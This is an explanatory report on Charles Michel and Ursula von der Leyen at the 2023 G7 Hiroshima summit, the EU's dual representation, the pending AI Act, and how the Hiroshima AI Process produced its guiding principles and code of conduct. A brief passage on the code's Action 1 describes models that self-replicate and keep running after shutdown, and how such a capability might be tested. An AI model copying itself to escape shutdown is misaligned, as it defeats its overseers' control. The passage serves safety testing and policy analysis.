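# Charles Michel, the 2023 G7 Hiroshima summit and the Hiroshima AI Process

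## How the European Union took part in the G7 summit

The leaders of the G7, an informal group of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, met in Hiroshima, Japan, from 19 to 21 May 2023. The European Union also takes part in the group. Charles Michel, president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, represented it at the summit. In the official photograph (Government of Japan, 2023), the two stand at opposite ends of a row of nine leaders. On the second day the leaders issued a joint communiqué that launched the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of talks on generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or music on request). By the end of October those talks had led to eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI.

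Michel was one of the nine leaders who issued the communiqué. What he could have contributed to its lines on AI depends a good deal on how the EU divides its representation at the G7 and on his role as President of the European Council, a body easily confused with the Council of the European Union and the Council of Europe.

### The G7 and the weight of its texts

The G7 began as a French initiative after the first oil crisis. Six countries met at Rambouillet in 1975, Canada joined the next year and the European Commission in 1977, according to the French Foreign Ministry. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the others suspended it for annexing Crimea. The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat, according to the European Business Review. A different country takes the chair each year and, according to the German Federal Government's *G7 Summit in Japan from 19 to 21 May*,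 decides the agenda. Japan held the chair in 2023 under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who comes from Hiroshima.

At first, representatives of the European Community, the EU's predecessor, could join G7 discussions only on matters where the Community had exclusive powers. They have taken part in every working session since the Ottawa summit of 1981. *Background Note and Facts about the EU's Role and Action* (2014), a European Council text archived by the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, describes the EU as a full member with all the responsibilities of membership. However, the EU is not counted among the seven and has no turn in the rotating chair, although it hosted the 2014 summit in Brussels after the leaders refused to go to Sochi.

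According to the same note, a summit communiqué is "politically binding" on all members. No parliament ratifies it, however, and no court can enforce it. In *Swimming in Murky Waters*, a study of EU diplomacy for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Kaczyński (2011) puts G8 and G20 meetings among the political activities that produce no legally binding document. He notes that because these meetings don't make law, the EU's governments can settle who speaks on what through ordinary conclusions, without a formal decision.

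Political promises still carry some weight. Kirton (2023), in *The Strong Performance of the 2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit*, puts members' compliance with the previous summit's priority commitments at 91 per cent, though he directs the G7 Research Group, which does the scoring, and governments can choose promises that are easy to keep. For AI, this means the communiqué put ministers under real pressure to hold the talks their leaders had announced, but did not oblige companies to do anything.

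### Why the EU sends two presidents

The EU sends two leaders to G7 summits, while most members send one, because its treaties divide the job of representing it abroad by subject. Under Article 15 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), the president of the European Council represents the Union on foreign and security policy. He shares this task with the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, without limiting the High Representative's own powers. Under Article 17, the Commission represents the Union on almost everything else, including trade, energy, climate and the rules for digital products. G7 summits cover both sets of subjects, so the presidents of both institutions attend.

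In March 2010 Herman Van Rompuy, then president of the European Council, and José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission, agreed in writing on some working rules. They would travel as one delegation and divide up the subjects before each meeting, and only one of them would state the EU's position on each subject. The text of the agreement appears in the Egmont Institute's *The Treaty of Lisbon* (2013).

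Hoffmeister (2017), in *Of Presidents, High Representatives and European Commissioners*, doubts that this can work neatly, since leaders' discussions move from one topic to another. He also describes rivalry between the two offices in the early years. Each G7 leader has a "sherpa", an official who prepares the summit and negotiates its documents. Under the 2010 rules, the EU's sherpa for these summits came from the European Council president's side, and the Commission's representative assisted. Hoffmeister instead assigns the preparatory work to the Commission president's economic adviser. Practice may have changed in between, or one account may be wrong. Van Rompuy and Barroso both left office in 2014, so Michel and von der Leyen may not have followed the same arrangement in 2023.

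Under the treaty's division of roles, AI fell to von der Leyen in May 2023 because it was a matter of market rules and digital policy. The European Commission (2023) published the remarks she made about it in the summit's opening session. The AI topic closest to Michel's role was foreign disinformation, one of several the leaders suggested for the talks. But the Commission also published von der Leyen's remarks on Ukraine from the next session, and the war there was clearly a matter of foreign and security policy. The division was therefore loose in practice, at least in letting von der Leyen speak on a subject that fell to Michel. The treaty's division is good evidence of who would have been expected to lead on AI, but rather weak evidence that Michel kept silent about it.

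### What Michel could and could not decide

Three bodies have confusingly similar names. The European Council, which Michel chaired, brings together the heads of state or government of the EU's member countries, along with its own president and the president of the Commission. The Council of the European Union, usually called "the Council", consists of one minister from each member country. The Council of Europe is a separate human-rights organisation, not an EU body. Michel and von der Leyen attended its summit in Iceland on their way to Japan, as von der Leyen had announced in *Statement by President von der Leyen at the joint press conference*. Even Hoffmeister, in a law-review article about these offices, at one point calls Van Rompuy "President of the Council" instead of President of the European Council.

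The difference between the Council of the European Union and the European Council matters most for AI. The Council of the European Union passes laws together with the European Parliament. The European Council sets the Union's general political direction and, in the words of Article 15, "shall not exercise legislative functions". With few exceptions, EU laws can start only from a Commission proposal.

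Michel could put AI on the agenda when the EU's leaders met, seek a common position among them, and report the result to the European Parliament. At a summit, he could raise the subject and join the other leaders in endorsing a text on it. He could not propose, amend or vote on an AI law. He also could not tell the Commission what to write, since Article 17 bars its members from taking instructions from any government or other institution. Nor could he set the EU's political direction alone, because the European Council normally decides by consensus and its president's task is to help the national leaders reach it. Von der Leyen had far more direct means of shaping AI policy because she led the Commission, which had drafted the EU's AI law and would sit in on the negotiations over it.

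Michel was Belgium's minister for development cooperation from 2007 to 2011 and its prime minister from 2014 to 2019. He presided over the European Council from December 2019 to November 2024, serving the two terms that the treaty allows. António Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, succeeded him. The EU kept its double representation under Costa, who was due to represent it alongside von der Leyen at the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, according to Press Club Brussels' *President Costa to travel to Évian, France for the G7 summit*.

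### Where the EU's AI Act stood that week

The EU's AI Act was still a bill at the time of the summit. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the member countries' ministers, meeting as the Council, had agreed their negotiating position in December 2022. On 11 May 2023, eight days before the summit began, the Parliament's Internal Market and Civil Liberties committees approved a draft position by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The whole Parliament still had to back that draft before talks with the Council could begin.

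The European Parliament held its full vote on the AI Act on 14 June, more than three weeks after the summit. Citeline's *EU AI Act Proposal Adopted By Parliament In Landslide Plenary Vote* gives the result as 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions. The vote approved only the text that the Parliament would take into negotiations with the Council and the Commission. The IAPP reported that the first round was to take place that evening. The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, and the EU adopted the law in 2024.

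Headlines have blurred this sequence. SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023) is one example. Its first sentence makes clear that the Parliament had adopted a negotiating position. The word "adopted" also appeared after the May committee vote, and a reader who saw it twice in five weeks could easily conclude that the EU already had an AI law when its presidents flew to Japan. Some of the reporting from the summit was more careful. Komiya and Mukherjee wrote for Reuters that the EU had "inched closer" to passing legislation, and Gulf Today reported that the full Parliament had yet to vote.

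Because of the timing, the two presidents could only tell the other leaders about an approach the EU was pursuing. The part of the bill most relevant to systems like ChatGPT was also the least settled. The two committees had only just added duties for companies that provide foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks), and the Parliament had not yet begun to negotiate those duties with the member countries.

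### AI on a crowded agenda

AI was a low priority at the Hiroshima summit. Kirton ranks six priorities for the summit, in this order: security, the economy, ecology and energy, food, health, and development. He places digital governance after all of them, and his summary of it does not mention AI. The main security issue was Russia's war against Ukraine, and President Volodymyr Zelensky's arrival in person on the last day was the summit's biggest surprise. The security agenda also covered nuclear weapons, given Hiroshima's history, and China's pressure on its neighbours. Concern about China shaped much of the economic agenda too. The leaders wanted to make supply chains less dependent on any single country and to find ways to resist a government that used trade as a weapon, an approach they called "de-risking, not de-coupling".

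The communiqué suggests that AI was a low priority at the summit. The G7 (2023) opened it with sixteen aims in two lists, starting with support for Ukraine and ending with international discussion of AI governance, just after migration and people-smuggling. The G7 Research Group's *2023 Hiroshima Summit* lists separate leaders' documents on Ukraine, nuclear disarmament, economic security, clean energy and food security, but the leaders did not issue a separate statement on AI until 30 October. Ten days after the summit, Kirton surveyed verdicts on it and found five schools of opinion, ranging from historic success to comprehensive failure. They disagreed about Ukraine, China, nuclear disarmament, fossil fuels and the G7's shrinking share of the world economy, and none based its verdict on AI.

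Perhaps more surprisingly, the leaders dealt with generative AI, which would hardly have come up a year earlier. OpenAI, an American company, had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months governments faced questions that existing rules did not clearly answer. Artists and writers accused AI companies of copying their work without permission to train such systems, and some had sued. Officials worried about cheap, convincing disinformation. On 16 May, three days before the summit opened, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate panel that government regulation would be "critical to mitigate the risks" of increasingly powerful models.

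Before the summit, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April and supported "risk-based" AI regulation, meaning rules that grow stricter as the possible harm grows. According to Komiya and Mukherjee, the G7 leaders agreed on Friday 19 May, the first day of the Hiroshima summit, to have a forum of ministers discuss generative AI before the end of the year. The leaders did not try to write risk-based rules at the summit.

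## What Michel and von der Leyen said about AI

At the summit's first session, von der Leyen told the other leaders what the EU wanted on AI, and the Commission published her words. The available record contains no statement on AI by Michel at Hiroshima. He may still have made one, since the leaders talked in private and the available accounts of his public remarks there contain only a few quoted sentences. He spoke about AI at the United Nations in September 2023 and again a year later, and he sounded much gloomier about it than von der Leyen had in Hiroshima.

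### Before the summit

All nine leaders had a short piece in *G7 Japan* (2023), the Global Governance Project's book accompanying the summit. The contents list from the G7 and G20 Research Groups gives the title of Michel's piece as "Stronger Together for the Common Good" and von der Leyen's as "Profound Change Afoot". The list includes articles on cryptocurrency, hazardous waste and tourism, but no title mentions AI. This is weak evidence of what the leaders were thinking by May, because the pieces under Giorgia Meloni's, Olaf Scholz's and Joe Biden's names are extracts from speeches they gave between January and March, weeks before the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki.

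On 15 May Michel and von der Leyen held a joint press conference about the trip. Von der Leyen's prepared outlook covered Ukraine, China, economic security, clean technology and infrastructure, but did not mention AI. She came closest when she spoke of protecting "a narrow set of advanced technologies" that would decide which countries had the military edge in the next generation. That set could well include AI. To protect these technologies, the Commission was considering screening European companies' investments abroad and tightening controls on advanced exports.

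Journalists had another chance to ask questions by video link on 18 May. According to Press Club's *Press briefing ahead of the G7 summit in Hiroshima* (2023), that briefing was off the record, so it adds nothing to either president's public statements.

### Michel's remarks at Hiroshima

The reports from Hiroshima show Michel talking about foreign policy. On 19 May he called on China to "press Russia to stop its military aggression" and said stable relations with Beijing were in both sides' interest, according to Espreso's *EU calls on Beijing to 'press Russia' to stop war in Ukraine* (2023), which relayed a CNN report. The Italian news agency AgenSIR quoted him on sanctions: "Russian diamonds are not forever." After meeting Zelensky, he backed work on financial aid for Ukraine beyond 2023, according to Agence Europe's *G7 expresses unwavering solidarity with Ukraine*. He also met Justin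 Trudeau, and the Canadian prime minister's office recorded that they discussed the crisis in Haiti and the peace talks between Armenia and Azerbaijan, in which Michel had a role.

Reporters in Hiroshima were mostly writing about the war, and Trudeau's staff wrote up the meeting for a Canadian audience, so either could have left out a remark by Michel about AI. The subjects he was reported as discussing fit his office, but that doesn't show that he left AI entirely to von der Leyen. He endorsed the communiqué, including its lines on AI, but so did eight other leaders, and the text doesn't show which of them cared about which line.

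### Von der Leyen's three sentences

Von der Leyen spoke about AI in a session on the global economy, digital policy and trade. The Commission's record of her remarks, *President von der Leyen at G7 Session I*, consists mostly of proposals on clean technology, such as joint targets for manufacturing capacity and a club for buyers and sellers of critical raw materials. AI comes last and takes up three sentences. She called its potential benefits for citizens and the economy "great", asked for guardrails that reflect democratic values, and listed the qualities that AI systems should have. The Commission labelled the text "quotes", so she may have said more.

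Von der Leyen's second sentence, "We need to agree to guardrails to develop AI in the EU", is odd because four of the nine leaders at the meeting came from countries outside the EU and had no say over its AI rules. If "we" meant the G7, "in the EU" makes little sense. If it meant the EU's institutions, she was telling her partners about the unfinished AI Act. The second reading fits the words better, though it makes the sentence less of a proposal to the G7 than it sounds.

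Her vocabulary was not especially European either. MLex's *Artificial intelligence 'guard rails' needed, EU and UK leaders agree* pointed out that she was echoing Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister. Agreement on the word did not settle much, since a guardrail can be a law with fines attached or a promise that a company makes about its own product. (The "EU leader" of that headline is von der Leyen, not Michel.)

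In her third sentence, von der Leyen was more specific, saying that AI systems should be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". She did not explain how governments should achieve this, and each requirement would commit them to something different.

Accuracy requires somebody to decide what counts as an error and how many errors are tolerable. That is feasible for software that looks for tumours in scans, because doctors can check its answers, but much harder for a chatbot that drafts letters or summarises a debate, where there may be no single right answer. Reliability means that a system keeps working when conditions change, so someone has to check it after release as well as before. Safety requires someone to judge the possible harm before a product reaches the public, and that judgement has little effect unless an authority can keep a dangerous product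 off the market.

Non-discrimination can conflict with accuracy when accuracy is measured only by an overall score. Suppose a hiring tool judges 95 per cent of applicants correctly, and a tenth of applicants belong to a minority. The tool could be judging 97 per cent of the majority correctly but only 77 per cent of the minority, and a regulator who looked only at the overall score would not notice. To find the gap, the regulator or the company has to compare results by group. This requires data on ethnicity, disability or religion, which companies often lack and European privacy law restricts them from collecting.

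Von der Leyen's phrase "regardless of their origin" has the largest consequences for trade. It makes the rules depend on where people use a system rather than where a company built it. An American or Chinese developer selling in Europe would then face the same requirements as a French one, and European companies could not complain that the rules held back only them. The Commission's AI Act proposal already covered foreign companies that put systems on the EU market. The EU can enforce such a rule at its own border, but it cannot impose the same standard on systems that Americans or Japanese use at home. Zawya's *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI* quoted her sentence and also reported the leaders' joint view that approaches to trustworthy AI "may vary".

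In her published remarks on AI, von der Leyen did not mention disinformation, copyright or weapons, or propose a new body or a deadline. The remarks, which were the EU's stated position at the summit, amount to a short description of the purpose of its pending AI law.

### September to November 2023

Von der Leyen went much further in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She repeated a warning from AI researchers and company heads that AI could pose a risk of human extinction, and proposed an international panel of AI experts modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. She had not hinted at either in her published Hiroshima remarks.

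Eight days later Michel addressed the UN General Assembly in New York. The prepared French text, *Rétablissons la confiance* ("Let us restore trust") (Michel, 2023), contains one sentence about AI. In it, he compared AI to the frantic nuclear arms race of the previous century and said that AI, above all in the military field, was becoming an area of geopolitical competition. The sentence comes in a passage about fading trust between countries and the danger that each will have to choose a camp. He described rivalry between governments and did not suggest that AI systems might escape human control.

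Michel offered no remedy specific to AI. He asked instead for changes to the UN: limits on the Security Council veto, more permanent members, and a place for regional organisations such as the African Union. He didn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, although officials were then drafting its texts. He mentioned the G7 only to complain that its members still hold almost absolute power over the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. He was addressing the whole UN membership, including many governments that resent that power, so promoting a G7 project would have been out of place. Still, the speech was an obvious opportunity to claim credit for the process if he saw it as his own achievement.

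On 30 October the G7 leaders published the guiding principles and the code of conduct. Von der Leyen's statement that day appears in the European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023). She called the benefits of AI "huge" but said its accelerating capacity brought "new challenges", which she did not specify in that passage. She called the EU a "regulatory frontrunner" because of the AI Act. In May she had asked for guardrails in the EU, and she now said the EU was also contributing to guardrails "at global level".

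She also claimed some credit for the result. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) quotes her as saying that the principles and the code "reflect EU values" and calling on developers to sign and implement the code "as soon as possible". In Hiroshima she had spoken of democratic values, which all the members could claim. The new phrase made the joint text sound European in origin, but her statement alone can't establish that it was. Her appeal to developers is more informative. Governments could not compel companies to follow a voluntary code, so she had to ask them. The Commission, meanwhile, presented the code as a complement to the binding rules that the EU was still negotiating.

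Three days later, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, she said that a system for handling the risks of very complex AI would need independent scientists to study the dangers, internationally accepted procedures to test for them, a duty to report and follow up serious incidents, and international alerts. Her proposal was far more detailed than anything she had said in Hiroshima, and it would shift some of the work from the companies to outsiders who could check on them.

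### Michel's fuller statement in 2024

Michel returned to AI at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2024, two months before he left office. He called data and AI "instruments of power, and even of economic and political subjugation and dominance", in the English wording of *"A Third World War is possible", says Charles Michel*, a summary by the UN's regional information centre in Brussels. He said they were now also weapons of war and that the world needed "to manage this progress on a global scale".

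The European Union's *Discours UNGA* (2024), a French draft of the speech, gives the argument around those lines. It still contains an editor's queries, and its passage on AI lacks the sentence UNRIC quotes next, which supports the UN Secretary-General's efforts, so the delivered speech differed at least a little. The passage begins with personal data, arguing that there is no freedom where each person is reduced to a target for advertisers or for surveillance and manipulation. It adds that people have already abused natural resources and should not make the same mistake with data, and that AI can be an extraordinary engine of progress, provided that it serves humanity and freedom.

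The draft also gives more detail on the remedy. It calls competition in technology healthy if it follows fair rules that everyone accepts and is accompanied by a worldwide dialogue. The French verb that UNRIC renders as "manage" is *encadrer*, which is closer to "set limits on." The draft says the EU takes part in the worldwide dialogue through the G7, its partnerships with other countries, and its work with the G77, a large group of developing countries, on a UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. It calls for the dialogue to include partners with whom the EU disagrees, particularly China. This passage is the closest either of his two UN speeches comes to linking AI with the G7, but it does not name the Hiroshima process.

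Michel did not say who would write or enforce the global rules. That gap is hard to overlook because, in the same speech, he told the Assembly that the Security Council "increasingly resembles one of the living dead".

### How far the two differed

Both presidents described AI as a source of prosperity that needs limits, but they wanted those limits for different reasons. At Hiroshima, von der Leyen treated AI as a product that might be faulty and could give wrong answers, break down, hurt someone or treat one group worse than another. Michel worried more that governments or companies would use AI that works as intended, such as an accurate and reliable surveillance system, to spy on people, dominate a rival or fight a war.

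Von der Leyen had the proposed AI Act, a code that companies could start using at once and, by November, a fairly detailed plan for testing and incident reports. But the proposed act excluded systems built only for military purposes, so her main instrument did not cover the danger Michel had singled out in 2023. His call for global rules covered that danger in principle but had no mechanism to carry it out.

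The treaty's division of labour may explain the difference between Michel's and von der Leyen's remarks on AI, but neither of them gave it as a reason. The occasions could explain it just as well. Michel was speaking to the whole UN about war and mistrust, and von der Leyen's best-known remarks on AI at the summit came in a session on the economy and trade.

Von der Leyen also went beyond market rules. At the summit's third session, on foreign and security policy, she wanted the G7 to discuss controls on exports and outbound investment in sensitive high-tech areas, as part of a tougher policy towards China (von der Leyen, 2023). She did not name AI, but such controls are a way to compete for power through technology, which was Michel's subject. By the G7 summit of June 2026, she was speaking about AI itself in those terms. According to the Greek outlet To Manifesto, she said that Europe and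 the United States "must become strong partners" in AI, and cited their common security interests. The first of her three priorities was closer cooperation in critical sectors, so that both sides could lead in adopting AI in healthcare and industry.

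## How the summit's mandate became principles and a code

Before the leaders met in Hiroshima, their digital ministers had written much of what the communiqué would contain on AI. Ten of the 59 paragraphs in the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which the ministers issued at Takasaki in April, are about AI. The ministers started from the AI principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. They also planned further talks on generative AI and suggested five topics, but the declaration does not name the talks or set a deadline for them.

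In paragraph 38 of the communiqué, the G7 leaders told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI Process through a working group. The ministers were to discuss generative AI by the end of 2023 with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an initiative the G7 had helped to launch in 2020. The leaders listed five topics for discussion, taken almost word for word from the April declaration: governance, intellectual property (including copyright), transparency, foreign information manipulation (including disinformation) and responsible use.

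In the communiqué that Michel and von der Leyen endorsed, the leaders asked only for discussions that "could include" the five topics. They did not specify an outcome, such as principles or a code, or mention safety testing, which became the first and longest item in the eventual code.

### A common goal and different laws

The leaders called trustworthy AI a "common vision and goal" but accepted that the "approaches and policy instruments" for reaching it "may vary across G7 members". The agreement therefore allowed the EU to continue with a binding law while the United States and Japan relied on guidance and company promises. The leaders also wanted these systems to be interoperable, so that companies could work under all of them. For instance, a developer might use the same test results to satisfy a regulator in Paris and a government guideline in Tokyo, though only the regulator could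 punish the developer for failing.

In April, the ministers had wanted "private sector-led" processes for writing technical standards. In May, the leaders dropped that phrase and added that work on standards should be "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Both changes suited the EU, whose bill would have had less force if industry standards could substitute for it, but neither text shows who asked for them. Changes to single words may not be significant. The ministers' April phrase "like-minded approaches" appeared without "like-minded" in May and with it again in December, with no visible change of policy.

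Hiroki Habuka, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, concluded that the G7 had not tried to harmonise its members' policies. In CSIS's *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, he put the EU and Canada on the side of comprehensive, binding rules, and Japan, Britain and the United States on the side of guidance for particular sectors. (He clips the key sentence of the communiqué, though, so that the goal itself seems to vary. In the full sentence only the methods do.)

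Habuka was also wary of the ministers' agreement on "risk-based" rules. In the EU bill, the term meant sorting AI systems into four categories according to their purpose and who used them, with social scoring by governments in the "unacceptable" category. In the risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, it meant judging each system by the likelihood and severity of harm. The EU and the United States could therefore both endorse risk-based rules and still regulate AI differently.

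Press reports from the following months show the same split. In July an official close to the Japanese deliberations told The Japan Times (2023) that Japan was leaning towards softer rules than the EU's, and that its approach would probably be closer to the American one. Japan hoped that AI would help its economy grow and make it a leader in advanced chips. According to the newspaper, this could weaken the EU's effort to turn its own requirements, such as disclosure of the copyrighted material used in training, into a world standard. The account came from one anonymous official, but Japan's position mattered because it was chairing the negotiation.

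CSIS's later study *Norms in New Technological Domains* attributes Japan's position to its limited power. Japan could not set standards through market power alone, as the United States could, or promote its rules worldwide, as the EU did, so it looked for core principles that both could accept. On that reading, Japan wanted a voluntary code from the start and was not just making a concession to Washington.

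The Commission accepted a voluntary text as a stopgap. Vera Jourova, its digital chief, told a forum in Kyoto in October that a code would act as a bridge until regulation was in place, Foo Yun Chee reported for Reuters. Japan and the United States were taking a more hands-off approach, so the code could be a lasting measure in Japan. The G7 reached its agreement while Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, was visiting Washington and New York to coordinate on AI, according to Table.Media's *G7 agree on code of conduct for AI* (2023), which relied on government sources.

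None of this evidence records what the delegates said to one another. It shows what governments wanted at home much more clearly than what each demanded from the code.

### From a questionnaire to a published code

The process began with an OECD questionnaire to the G7 members about generative AI. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* presents their answers, with a short overview of the technology's development. Canada's privacy commissioner later told members of the Canadian parliament, as openparliament.ca records, that disinformation ranked first among the risks, followed by copyright, privacy, and then bias and discrimination.

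The questionnaire measured what worried governments, not how often harm occurs. It covered only seven countries and the EU, so one different answer might have reordered the ranking. The answers also reflect the first half of 2023, when ChatGPT was only a few months old. Still, the ranking differs noticeably from the finished code's list of dangers, which starts with weapons and puts disinformation sixth. The drafters did not call that list a ranking, but governments' main worries in the survey clearly did not determine its order.

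The digital ministers welcomed the OECD's report on 7 September 2023. They met by video for one hour, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023), so officials had presumably settled the text beforehand. The discussions that the leaders had ordered now turned to drafting. In that day's G7 statement, the ministers called a code for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society" and listed ten possible principles. These already covered security, public reporting and watermarks, but not data or copyright, which the ministers said they would continue to consider. The ministers also explained what "may vary" could mean, saying that countries might apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture.

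By October the draft had an eleventh principle, on data. The European Commission announced a public survey on the draft on 13 October, on the page for its *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, and closed it a week later. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence*, the replies were to inform the EU's position in the remaining negotiations. On the survey form, which the consulting firm EY (2023) completed on the last day, the Commission assured respondents that the principles were voluntary and would not affect the talks on the AI Act.

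That assurance worried the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. In *ICCL submission on G7 generative AI consultation*, Shrishak (2023) objected on the council's behalf that the principles would give people harmed by an AI system no regulator to complain to and no way to go to court.

Japan ran its own consultation from 24 October to 5 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on International Draft Guiding Principles*. The G7 published the final text on 30 October, six days before that consultation closed, so responses that arrived after publication could influence only a later revision.

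The drafters mostly softened the text during October. In the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, principle 11 called for "data input controls and audits", and organisations were to commit to safeguards for personal data and copyrighted material before and during training. The final principle drops the audits and only encourages organisations to manage the quality of their data, although its title refers to "protections" for personal data and intellectual property. The drafters also added "where technically feasible" to the principle on watermarks. They removed a flat statement that organisations should not develop systems that violate human rights, but kept a warning against developing or deploying systems in ways that pose "substantial risks" to those rights. A few changes strengthened the text, such as the addition of evaluation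 reports to the information that developers should share.

In their statement of 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code and called on developers to commit to the code. The final principles still contain a promise to write a code of conduct, even though the leaders published the code the same day, which suggests haste.

### What the eleven principles cover

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* is five pages long. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* repeats each principle as an "action" and adds detail, mostly about how a developer might carry it out.

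Principles 1 and 2 cover how developers should look for problems. Before release, they should have their own staff and independent outsiders test a system, partly through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They should also track data and decisions so that someone can trace a fault to its source. After release, they should keep watching for weaknesses, accidents and misuse. The code suggests contests or prizes for outsiders who report flaws responsibly.

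Principles 3 and 4 cover what developers disclose. For each significant new release, they should publish a report on what the system can do, where it fails and which uses are unsuitable. Under the code, this report should include the results of red-teaming and details of safety evaluations. Developers should also share information with other companies, governments and researchers about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. However, each developer decides what is "appropriate" to share, and it has a reason to keep quiet about embarrassing faults.

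Principles 5 and 6 cover a developer's internal policies and security. The developer should write and publish policies for managing risk and, under the code, also train its staff to follow them. It should protect its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's supervision, so the code includes limits on access, regular security reviews and a programme to detect threats from the developer's own employees.

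Principle 7 is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content. A developer should mark what its systems produce, for example with a watermark, and offer a tool for checking whether a picture or text came from those systems. The mark should identify the model or service, but need not identify the user. It helps people recognise a fake photograph only if the photograph was made with a participating company's system and the mark survives. A photograph without a mark could still be fake, because it could have been made with another company's software.

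Under principles 8 to 10, developers should invest in safety research, give priority to systems that help with problems such as climate change, health and education, and support international technical standards. Principle 9, on social benefit, would be especially hard to break because the G7 did not define how much priority is enough. A company that built one medical tool and twenty advertising tools could claim to follow it.

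Principle 11 covers data and intellectual property. Developers should manage their training data to reduce harmful bias, and are encouraged to adopt safeguards for privacy and copyright. Suggested measures include testing whether a system reveals confidential information. Developers should also comply with the law, which already applied to them. This is thin treatment of copyright, which governments had ranked second among the risks.

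### Action 1 and its list of dangers

Action 1 of the code expands principle 1, keeping its wording almost unchanged and adding instructions for testing. Developers should test in secure environments, at several points in a system's life and especially before release, and keep their technical documentation up to date.

They should also pay attention to seven kinds of danger. The first is that AI might make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, including for non-state groups. The second is cyberattacks, although, according to the text, the same abilities can help defenders and a developer may have good reason to keep them in a system. The third is threats to health and safety, such as a system that interferes with critical infrastructure, and the fourth is models that copy themselves or train other models. The fifth covers bias, discrimination and breaches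 of privacy law, and the sixth covers threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation. The seventh is a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, community or field of activity.

The code leaves much to the developer's judgment, including how to respond to evidence that a model can self-replicate. A model that could copy itself to other computers might keep running after its developer had switched off the original. To test for this, a developer could put the model on an isolated network, give it the tools that a real user might give it, and see whether it can start a working copy on a second machine. If it succeeded in three attempts out of a hundred, the developer would have to decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or abandon it, because the code sets no numerical threshold for that decision.

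### What the texts leave out

The code has no numerical thresholds. The G7 did not define "the most advanced" systems by computing power, number of users or test scores, so a company has to decide for itself whether the code covers its products. The code also sets no deadline for reporting an incident or for a company that signs to have its policies in place. It includes no fines and does not allow any authority to order a company to withdraw a model. On monitoring, the governments promised only to develop proposals.

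In CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson judged the eleven items "too vague" for developers to implement without further detail. They wanted the code to succeed, and the Japanese government supported their work. But the vagueness probably helped the G7 reach agreement. Governments that disagreed about binding rules would have found it harder to agree on a threshold in the few weeks between the September meeting and publication. A loose text can also suit both a university laboratory and a large company.

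The texts also set no limits on governments' own military use of AI. Weapons appear in the code only as something a developer's model might help someone build or use. The code that the G7 leaders welcomed in October therefore covered almost none of the military rivalry that Michel had described at the United Nations in September.

### The December version for all AI actors

The October principles are mainly for organisations that develop advanced AI. On 1 December the digital ministers adopted a version for everyone involved with it, including companies that build products on someone else's model and people who use those products. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* contains the original eleven principles, which all of these groups should follow "when and as relevant and appropriate". The ministers conceded that only developers can carry out some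 of them. A school that uses a chatbot, for example, cannot secure the model's weights.

The ministers added a twelfth principle, on responsible use. It calls on people and organisations to improve their own understanding of AI and, where appropriate, other people's, including how AI can worsen the spread of disinformation. It also encourages them to share information about new risks. The October text had already extended the principles to all AI actors where applicable, so the change was smaller than it looks. The code of conduct remained a document for developers.

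This version became part of the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework, which the ministers endorsed the same day. The framework combines the OECD's report, the two sets of principles, the code and joint projects such as a "Global Challenge" to test ways of countering disinformation. In the G7's statement of 1 December 2023, the ministers called the result the "first successful international framework" of its kind, although the code was only a month old. For 2024, when Italy would chair the G7, they planned to seek support from governments outside the group, persuade more developers to commit to the code and publish a list of those that did.

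## How the code is applied and how it compares with EU law

In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, the digital ministers promised to develop ways of monitoring how organisations applied the code, because they wanted more information than their planned list of committed developers would provide. The OECD then wrote a questionnaire for this purpose, known as the reporting framework. Twenty organisations from ten countries tested a draft between July and September 2024, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives 7 February 2025 as the date the final version opened.

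### How an organisation reports

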